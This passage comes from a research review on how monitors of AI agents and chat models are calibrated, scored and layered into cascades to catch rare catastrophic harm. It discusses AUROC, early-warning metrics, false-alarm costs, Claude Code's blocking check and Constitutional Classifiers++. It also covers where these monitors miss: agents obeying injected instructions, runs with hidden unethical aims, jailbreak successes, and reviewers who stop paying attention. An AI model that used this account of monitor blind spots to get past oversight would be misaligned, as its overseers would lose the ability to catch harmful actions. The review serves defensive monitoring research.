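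The team records how scores usually change during successful runs, then sets a threshold for each moment so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs ever cross it. In tests with simulated and real robots, the monitor raised alarms close to the moment human annotators had marked as the start of the failure. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed and successful runs, was up to 11.7 points higher than that of the best competing classifier.

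The false-alarm guarantee didn't produce these good results, because failed runs play no part in setting the threshold. Even with random scores, a monitor with a 5% limit on false alarms would meet that limit, but it would catch only about 5% of failures. Luo and colleagues' experiment with random scores had the opposite result, with few misses and almost constant false alarms.

E-valuator's main guarantee is also of this kind. Sadhuka and colleagues say that a user could limit misses instead by swapping the roles of success and failure, while Schirmer and colleagues write that E-valuator has no such guarantee. Taken literally, the swap gives a test that treats every run as failing until its scores are good enough to clear it. This limits misses but provides no rule for when to raise an alarm on a run that hasn't been cleared. A developer could instead keep the original ratio and limit misses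 by setting its threshold on failing runs, as Schirmer and colleagues do for their own monitor. They tested this only in mathematics, where the miss rate stayed within the limit. But when the limit was low, the false-alarm rate was high, especially for Claude, which made few mistakes.

Luo and colleagues had more success with a driver warning system that keeps misses within a limit. On one set of real driving data, its false-alarm rate was well below 1%. The system needed only 50 to 70 unsafe examples, but these were easy to find because a situation counted as unsafe whenever another vehicle came within a set distance.

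## How should monitors be tested on rare catastrophes?

A conformal threshold keeps an error rate within a limit, but it doesn't show which of two monitors is better. To compare monitors, researchers need a score, and some common scores favor monitors that miss every catastrophe.

Accuracy, the share of runs that a monitor classifies correctly, is the worst of these measures. If one run in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate, while one that catches every catastrophe but raises false alarms on 1% of the other runs is only about 99% accurate.

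### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on how rare harm is. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A monitor that scores runs at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

AUROC ignores severity. Suppose 99% of the harmful runs in a test are nuisances and 1% are catastrophes. One monitor scores every nuisance above all the harmless runs and every catastrophe below them, so its AUROC is 0.99. A second monitor scores every catastrophe above all the harmless runs, and scores a nuisance above a harmless run 98% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.98. The first monitor has the higher AUROC even though it misses every catastrophe.

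AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including many that would cause too many false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but when its threshold was set to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

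A monitor's AUROC can fall even as it catches more cases at a fixed false-alarm limit. In a test on predicting refusals, Gao changed a probe's training to concentrate on low false-alarm rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% false-alarm limit the probe caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A similar change aimed at a 5% limit made the probe worse, so this is not a reliable way to improve monitors.

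### Scoring alarms against the onset

AUROC ignores timing as well. De Negri and colleagues' experiments on repetition loops used a protocol called PREWARN, which De Negri and colleagues designed to measure whether alarms come early enough. It has three steps:

1. Set the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms on validation runs within a chosen budget.
2. Run the monitor on new runs with this threshold.
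3. Compare its alarms with the onset that annotators marked in each failed run.

The early-warning rate is the share of detected failures in which the first alarm came before the onset. Warning coverage is the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that the monitor flags. A monitor that flags text everywhere also gets high coverage, so the protocol reports the share of tokens flagged before that window. It compares the early-warning rate with that of random alarms, which sometimes come before the onset by luck.

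The team sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three models, Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Claude Sonnet 5 identified the loops and where they began, and people checked its labels on the test responses that reached the length limit. These are the results for probes on the models' own activations, with a false-alarm budget of 5%:

| Model | AUROC | Early-warning rate | Early-warning rate of random alarms | Warning coverage |
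|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 19% |
| Llama | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 9% |
| Mistral | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 3% |

All three probes look almost perfect by AUROC, but the one for Mistral usually fires after the loop has begun. AUROC doesn't reflect this delay because it uses only the highest score in each response, wherever that score occurs. To show this, De Negri and colleagues altered the scores of several Apertus probes without changing the highest score in any response. The early-warning rate was 1–2% when they lowered all the other scores to the minimum and 95–96% when they shuffled the scores within each response, but the AUROC was the same in both cases.

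The problem also affects which monitor a developer chooses. The team ranked 27 ways of training a probe for Apertus and measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking by warning coverage on test data agreed only weakly with the ranking by AUROC on validation data (0.33), but almost perfectly with the ranking by warning coverage on validation data (0.94). The AUROC ranking was fairly stable between the two datasets (0.79), which suggests that it agreed weakly with warning coverage because the two metrics measure different things, not just because AUROC was noisy.

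De Negri and colleagues mention a similar problem in medicine. A widely used model for predicting sepsis had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.62 on those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. On predictions made before clinicians had recognized sepsis, it was 0.47, no better than chance. Its predictions may have partly reflected the clinicians' suspicions.

Repetition loops are an imperfect stand-in for catastrophes. They occurred in 3–9% of test responses. Every loop counted equally, so the experiment did not test severity. Some of the early warning may also come from response length, because on Apertus and Llama most loops began after a healthy response would have ended. On prompts from two new sources, the Llama probe's early-warning rate fell to 20%.

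PREWARN counts any alarm before the onset as early, even one at the first token. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives credit only if the first alarm comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. In one test, users split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. A monitor that rated each of the agent's actions in context had an AUROC of 0.95 and caught 94% of harmful runs at a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. But only 43% of its first alarms on harmful runs fell within the credited window. Almost all the others were too early, often at preparatory steps.

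Penalizing early alarms on harmful runs suits a monitor that detects harm but can be unfair to one that forecasts it. If 80% of the completions of a harmless-looking prefix are harmful, an alarm there is sensible. The number of harmless runs a monitor stops already shows whether it raises alarms too readily, so a test doesn't also need to penalize it for early alarms on harmful runs.

### The forecaster's dilemma

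After a disaster, people often praise whoever predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that this is a bad way to judge forecasts, because if only the disasters count, a forecaster can do well by always predicting disaster.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs end in catastrophe, and all 10 are among 20 runs that look risky. Three monitors predict the probability of catastrophe, and a researcher compares them by squared error, where lower is better:

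| Prediction | Error on the 10 catastrophes | Error on all 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for the 20 risky runs, 0% for the rest | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1% for every run | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| 100% for every run | 0 | 0.99 |

On the catastrophes alone, constant alarm looks perfect. On all the runs, it is by far the worst.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal for continuous outcomes. They simulated a forecaster with the best possible information and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the forecaster. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12. The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict, as rare catastrophes usually are.

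A miss rate has the same weakness. Researchers calculate it only from harmful runs, so it means little unless they also report the false-alarm rate.

Keeping all the runs but giving catastrophes more weight doesn't solve the problem either. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than their true beliefs. Weighting runs by their outcomes makes a proper rule improper, because it rewards monitors for exaggerating small risks, as does a training loss that penalizes misses more heavily.

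### Scores that emphasize severe harm

The remedy is to put the weight on levels of harm instead of on runs. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, or threshold-weighted CRPS, does this for monitors that predict a whole distribution:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) · (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here y is the harm that occurred and F(z) is the predicted probability that harm would be at most z. The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if harm was at most z and 0 otherwise. The expression in brackets is the error in a yes-or-no forecast about whether harm would exceed z. The score adds up the squared errors for all levels of z, with weights w(z) that the researcher chooses in advance. If every weight is 1, the score is the ordinary CRPS.

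Suppose a researcher cares only about harm above 10, so w(z) is 1 from 10 upwards and 0 below. Prefix B has a 1% chance of a harm of 100. If a monitor gives a probability q to the harm of 100 and the remaining probability to 0, its score is 90(1 − q)² after a catastrophe and 90q² after a harmless run. These are the expected scores, where lower is better:

| Predicted probability of catastrophe | Expected score |
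|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 |
| 1% | 0.891 |
| 50% | 22.5 |
| 100% | 89.1 |

The correct forecast scores best and constant alarm scores much worse, but a monitor that never predicts a catastrophe scores almost as well as the correct forecast. The expected difference between these two close scores would be twice its standard error after about 1,600 runs, including about 16 catastrophes.

Weighting doesn't necessarily make a test more sensitive. When Lerch and colleagues compared a correct forecast with one that had the wrong tails, the unweighted logarithmic score, −log of the probability or density the forecast gave to what happened, was competitive with the weighted scores. This fits the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which comparing likelihoods over all the data is the most powerful way to decide between two fully specified distributions. The logarithmic score would also distinguish the first two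 monitors in the table after a single catastrophe, because a forecast of 0% would then get an infinite penalty.

A weighted score is still useful if every monitor makes some errors and the researcher cares most about errors in high-harm cases. But it can't make up for a test set with too few catastrophes.

### Harmless runs in the test set

A monitor that always raises an alarm can also score well on a benchmark that includes harmless runs, if harmful runs are much more common there than in real use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether people and models can tell from the start of an agent's run that it will end in misconduct. It contains 1,000 paired trajectories of 5 to 10 steps, written by GPT-5-mini, in which an agent does a task either honestly or with a hidden unethical aim. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In one example, the agent publishes admissions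 criteria and adjusts their weights, which looks routine but makes it possible to favor chosen PhD candidates later.

| Monitor | F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Probe on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.774 |
| Constant alarm | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.222 |

Half the trajectories are unethical, so constant alarm would be right half the time and miss nothing, which gives an F1 of 2/3.

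Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B got the same 0.667, ahead of GPT-4o, probably because they called nearly every trajectory unethical. The human score comes from a sample of the trajectories, and the developers excluded annotators whose F1 was below 0.3, so it may somewhat overstate how well people do.

The developers also recalculated the results for a setting in which 8% of runs are unethical. Gemma 3 27B missed 14% of the unethical runs, and only 35% of its alarms would be right. GPT-5.4 missed 31%, but all its alarms would be right. Many operators would prefer GPT-5.4, although its F1 is lower. The 8% figure comes from malicious user requests, and misconduct by agents may be much rarer. Gemma's results imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 14%. At that rate, if one run in 10,000 were unethical, only about one alarm in 1,600 would be right.

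Forecasting was also much harder longer before the harm. When Gemma 3 27B was given only the first 40% of the harmless-looking steps, its average F1 fell to 0.26.

*PreAct-Bench* can't show whether a monitor's probabilities are right, because each prefix has only one written ending. It also had people rate from 0 to 5 how likely each run was to end badly, and compared their ratings with models' predictions. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B agreed with people more closely than the ordinary version, even though its F1 was much lower (0.588 against 0.796). But the ratings are opinions rather than measured frequencies, and the raters agreed with each other only moderately.

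### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate

StreamGuard's mean and maximum versions had different false-alarm rates, so their results don't show which one ranks prefixes better. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) shows how to make a fairer comparison. It compares 38 activation-based monitors with a simple alternative, the model's own refusals, on 15 language models.

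The test used 2,248 requests, reworded so that many harmful ones looked innocent and many harmless ones looked suspicious. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the team set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused, so the monitors could differ only in how many harmful requests they caught.

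Latent Guard compares a request's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. It caught 23% of harmful requests when it read the activations at the end of the user's instruction, and 44% when it read them just before the reply. The 44% seems much better than the model's 32% refusal rate, but the median gain within a model was only 7 percentage points.

Much of that gain came from a flaw in the labels. The team counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a list. They checked 135 replies to harmful requests that didn't count as refusals, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Monitors built to detect refusals instead of harm caught 40–45% of harmful requests, about as many as Latent Guard. Latent Guard's advantage seems to come largely from detecting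 whether the model will refuse.

The choice of harmless requests also affected the results. When thresholds were set using only harmless requests that contained alarming words, some probes beat the model's refusals by about 50 percentage points. But at the same threshold, one of these probes flagged 59% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, while the models refused 4%. Comparing detectors at matched false-alarm rates is therefore fair only if the harmless cases resemble those in real use.

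These monitors evaluate requests rather than unfinished runs, so the study doesn't measure early warning. It does show that easy test cases reveal little, since every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on requests similar to the training data.

Researchers also need to check the false-alarm rate on the test runs. In Gao's agent experiment, thresholds meant to keep false alarms within 10% produced rates of 19–20% on new cases.

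### A test of average against tail targets

None of these experiments compares average and tail targets on graded harm at the same false-alarm rate. A fair test would compare how much harm each monitor's alarms prevent. The monitors' losses can't be compared because they measure different things, and no loss can rank monitors that output only CVaR.

The researchers would need to know the true risks. They could let an agent work on mock websites where a random draw decides what follows from each action. A made-up police tip might go to spam 99% of the time and lead to an arrest 1% of the time, with the odds depending on details of the page that the monitor can read. The test would have five steps:

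1. Sample rollouts from many prefixes, and have a judge grade the damage in each one, for example as 0, 1, 10 or 100.
2. Train copies of one model on the same rollouts, changing only the target and the output or loss it requires. The targets would include the mean, the maximum, a high quantile, CVaR and the mean of H^1.5, which gives severe harm extra weight.
3. Set the thresholds so that all the monitors have the same false-alarm rate, and repeat this at several rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%.
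4. Let every test run finish in the mock-up despite any alarms, and record when each alarm and each harm occurred.
5. Divide the harm that came after the first alarm in each run by the total harm in all runs. This is the share of harm that halting at the alarm would have prevented.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) uses a similar measure for monitors that predict when a language model's training will fail. With one false alarm allowed per five healthy training runs, the best monitor caught 41% of failures and saved 20% of the compute budget per failed run. The compute saved reflects timing as well as detection, because an early alarm saves more than a late one.

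Knowing the true risks would make the results less noisy. If a monitor halts 1,000 runs at prefix B, the harm it prevents is 1,000 on average, but the total would typically vary by about 300 by chance. The researchers could instead credit each alarm with the known average harm that would have followed, which is 1 per run. They could also include risky websites at 100 times their natural frequency and count each of those runs as a hundredth of a run.

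Two details could bias the comparison. First, a quantile monitor may give many prefixes the same score, so the researchers would have to break ties at random to reach the chosen false-alarm rate. Second, that rate counts only harmless runs, so it doesn't penalize alarms on runs that are certain to cause minor harm. Halting prefix A, which always leads to a harm of 1, never causes a false alarm. Halting prefix B causes one 99% of the time, even though it prevents the same harm on average. The researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with the same total number of halted runs for each monitor.

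Researchers should also train a second set of monitors on severity scores capped at 10 and test them on the full scale. This would show how much of a tail target's benefit comes from making up for a compressed scale.

With exact scores and one decision per run, halting the runs with the highest mean harm prevents the most harm for a given number of halted runs. So if a monitor trained on CVaR prevented more harm than one trained on the mean, the tail target would have helped it learn. If it prevented more catastrophes but less harm overall, the choice between the two would depend on how much extra weight catastrophes deserve. If the monitor trained on the mean of H^1.5 prevented as many catastrophes as the CVaR monitor, developers could get the benefit of a tail target by changing the severity scale and still training on an average.

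## What do extra false alarms cost?

Suppose one agent run in 100,000 is headed for catastrophe, and a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In 100,000 runs, it raises about 100 false alarms and at most one correct alarm. For half of its alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001%. The operator would need about 100,000 harmless calibration runs to guarantee a rate that low.

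These rates count whole runs. A rate per action can look low even when many runs contain a false alarm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions by Claude Code, a coding agent. If the errors are independent, a run with 100 harmless actions has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets thresholds on whole sessions because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

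### Halting, pausing and checking again

Whether 100 false alarms per catastrophe is too many depends on what each alarm costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose a catastrophe does harm L, each alarm costs c, and the response to an alarm stops a share s of the catastrophes. Alarms then pay for themselves as long as there are fewer than sL/c of them per catastrophe. In this invented example, L is $100,000, one run in 100,000 is catastrophic, and the monitor flags every catastrophe in time:

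| What an alarm does | Cost per alarm | Catastrophes stopped | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts the run | $50 | 100% | 2% |
| Pauses it for a careful reviewer | $5 | 90% | 18% |
| Pauses it for an inattentive reviewer | $5 | 10% | 2% |
| Sends it to a stronger monitor | $0.05 | 80% | Above 100% |

In the last row, sending every run to the stronger monitor would be worth the money, leaving aside the cost of acting on its verdicts. The other rates are upper limits, not recommendations, because each loosening of the threshold has to prevent enough loss to cover the cost of the extra alarms. With the careful reviewer, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% adds 900 alarms per catastrophe, at a cost of $4,500. That is worthwhile only if the looser threshold catches at least another 5% of catastrophes.

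Real reviewers may be closer to the inattentive one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users, but real users also approve 97% of prompts.

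False alarms therefore also make a reviewer more likely to dismiss a true alarm. A reviewer who sees 100 false alarms for each true one is in much the same position as those testers.

Some responses make a false alarm much less harmful. When Claude Code's check blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, it goes to a human, or stops if no human is available. A false alarm usually causes one retry. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes another mild response, in which a request that sets off an alarm goes to a less capable model. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions diverted this way, knowing that many of the alarms would be false.

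### Two-stage cascades

In a two-stage cascade, an alarm from the first monitor only triggers a second, more careful check. Claude Code's check is built like this. A language model first answers yes or no in a single token, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it answers yes, it looks at the action again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured the results with and without the second stage:

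| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed 95% of the false alarms, but it dismissed about one in nine of the dangerous actions the first stage had caught. The miss rates are rough because the test included only 52 dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

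A cascade can catch only what its first stage flags, so the first stage needs to be sensitive to tail risk. It can tolerate more false alarms because the second stage can remove most of them. If one run in 100,000 is catastrophic, a first stage with a 5% false-alarm rate escalates about 5,000 harmless runs for each catastrophe. If the second stage wrongly confirms 1% of those, 50 false alarms remain.

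The second stage also has to forecast, though. If it checks only whether the text is already harmful, it will dismiss every early warning.

The second monitor also can't remove false alarms that come from chance. Suppose the first stage flags 100 prefixes like prefix B, each with a real 1% risk of catastrophe. However carefully the second monitor reads them, it can't pick out which will end badly, because that hasn't been determined yet. It can estimate the risk more accurately, perhaps by sampling rollouts in a mock-up, and it can watch the rest of the run more closely. But if 99 of the prefixes were safe, one was certain to end in catastrophe, and the first monitor couldn't tell them apart, a better monitor could remove all 99 false alarms.

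### Constitutional Classifiers++ on live traffic

The best-documented cascade is Constitutional Classifiers++, which guards Claude against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is the probe that Cunningham and colleagues trained with a weighted loss. The probe reuses activations Claude has already computed, so the team estimates it needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate 4-billion-parameter model. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block it. Averaging helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

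The team ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic for a month in a shadow deployment (a trial whose verdicts normally don't affect users). The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Out of 100,000 queries, that is about 5,500 second-stage checks and 50 refusals. If only one of those queries is a real attempt to build a weapon and the system catches it, the second stage has cut the false alarms from about 5,500 to 49.

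Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs:

| System | Added computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
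| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the cost of the final system at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run the model itself.

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Attackers found one such attack against the final system in about 198,000 attempts and over 1,700 hours of work, and no attack got answers to all eight. But even at the previous cascade's vulnerability rate, 198,000 attempts would have found one or none almost half the time. The final system therefore used much less computation with no visible loss of protection, but the results are weak evidence that the probe made it safer.

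Kramár and colleagues rely on a probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and send the 8% of cases in between to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars are wide. For rare catastrophes the lower cutoff matters most, because the language model never checks cases that score below it.

### Stopping runs that will fail anyway

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to save computation by ending agent runs that are predicted to fail at their task. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe estimates the chance of failure from the agent's activations. If the estimate is above that round's threshold, the run ends without a second check. The paper calls this series of gates a "cascade".

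With several gates, false alarms add up. If each of two gates lets through 98% of successful runs, the pair lets through between 96% and 98%, depending on how far they stop the same runs. Ruan and colleagues therefore limit the total loss:

1. For each gate, use successful calibration runs to find thresholds that let through at least 85%, 90%, 95%, 98% or 99% of successful runs, with 95% confidence. A gate can also be switched off.
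2. Try all 46,656 combinations on a separate set of tasks. Keep those that let through the target share of successful runs plus a margin of two percentage points, and choose the one that saves the most computation.
3. For a formal guarantee, freeze this choice and test it once on new successful runs.

Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that 99% of successful runs survive requires at least 299 successful runs, which are far easier to collect than 299 catastrophes.

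Ruan and colleagues tested three small language models in a crafting game and a simulated online shop. When the gates were allowed to lose up to 10% of successful runs, they saved between 25% and 60% of the generated tokens, compared with 3% to 40% for the best single gate. With a 5% limit, they saved between 14% and 45%. The average share of successful runs that survived stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target. The researchers counted only tokens, so they don't know how much time or money the method saves, or how much an operator would gain by using the saved tokens for new attempts.

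A false-alarm rate of 10% is tolerable here because failures are common and a wrong stop usually means repeating one run. If one run in 100,000 were catastrophic, the same rate would produce 10,000 false alarms for each true one. When the method has too few successful runs to calibrate a gate, the gate stops nothing. This fallback avoids stopping successful runs, but in a catastrophe monitor it would let every catastrophe through.

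### Is a stop before the harm a mistake?

Developers of chat monitors disagree about whether to count an alarm as false if it comes before any harmful text. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, treat such alarms as errors. Their method turns a classifier for finished replies into a live monitor by tracking typically 32 internal features that are more active in unsafe text than in safe text. People marked the first explicitly harmful token in each of 300 replies, and the team compared the positions of these tokens with the points where three monitors stopped the text. NExT-Guard's stopping points had a similar distribution to the marked positions. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and Li and colleagues' monitor stopped earlier overall, which Fang and colleagues call premature and attribute to overreacting to keywords.

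*PGuard* (2026) instead treats early stops as a benefit. It reports that, of the unsafe replies its monitor detected, 86.3% were flagged within the first 10% of the text. Kavumba and colleagues likewise count an alarm before the harm as on time, because their monitor is meant to forecast harm. *FreoStream* (2026), however, argues that live monitors block too much sensitive but harmless content because they can't see the tokens still to come.

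The NExT-Guard experiment can't settle the matter, because all 300 replies turned harmful, so no early stop could count as a false alarm. To find out whether the monitors forecast the harm or merely reacted to a keyword, the team would also have needed harmless replies with similar openings.

*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark, SingStreamBench, that includes such replies. Its developers had a language model continue harmless openings safely, so any alarm on these replies is false by either standard. But in replies that turn harmful, the benchmark labels every token before the harm begins as safe, which penalizes a monitor for correctly predicting the harm. The benchmark also doesn't show how often such openings end safely in practice, because the model was told to write safe endings.

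A better test would sample completions from the point where the monitor stopped the output. If 80% of them are harmful, the stop was a sensible forecast. If only 5% are, the stop looks more like a reaction to a keyword, though a 5% risk can still justify stopping when the harm is severe.

Some prompts in SingStreamBench mix one unsafe question with up to three safe ones, so a monitor that correctly forecasts harm and stops the reply at the start also withholds the safe answers. In a chat, waiting until the harm begins would often do little damage, unlike in the case of the false police tip.

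### Target, threshold or second stage?

The easiest way to make a monitor more or less cautious is to change its threshold. If harm is binary and the monitor ranks prefixes well, lowering the threshold produces the same extra alarms as a tail target would. An operator can also set several thresholds on one score, for example sending a run to a second monitor at a risk of 0.1%, pausing it at 5% and halting it at 50%. A monitor trained on the maximum of 16 rollouts is poorly suited to this, because it barely distinguishes between high risks.

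Changing the target makes sense when the monitor ranks the wrong runs first, for example because the judge's scale is capped. A tail target can partly correct the ranking, but the developer has to retrain the monitor whenever the operator wants a different degree of caution.

Anthropic made Fable 5's biology classifier cautious by training it on a very broad definition of what to block. To narrow that definition, the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules with expert advice, making new training data and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Raising the old classifier's threshold would have been quicker, but it would probably have let through more dangerous requests too, because that classifier was worse at telling them from harmless ones.

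A second stage works best when most false alarms come from the first monitor's mistakes and the system can hold the next action until the check finishes. Claude Code holds risky commands this way, so even a slow check can prevent an irreversible action. The operator pays for the extra computation, and the second monitor adds some misses by dismissing correct alarms. To reduce those misses, the operator could keep watching dismissed runs more closely or require human approval before any irreversible step.
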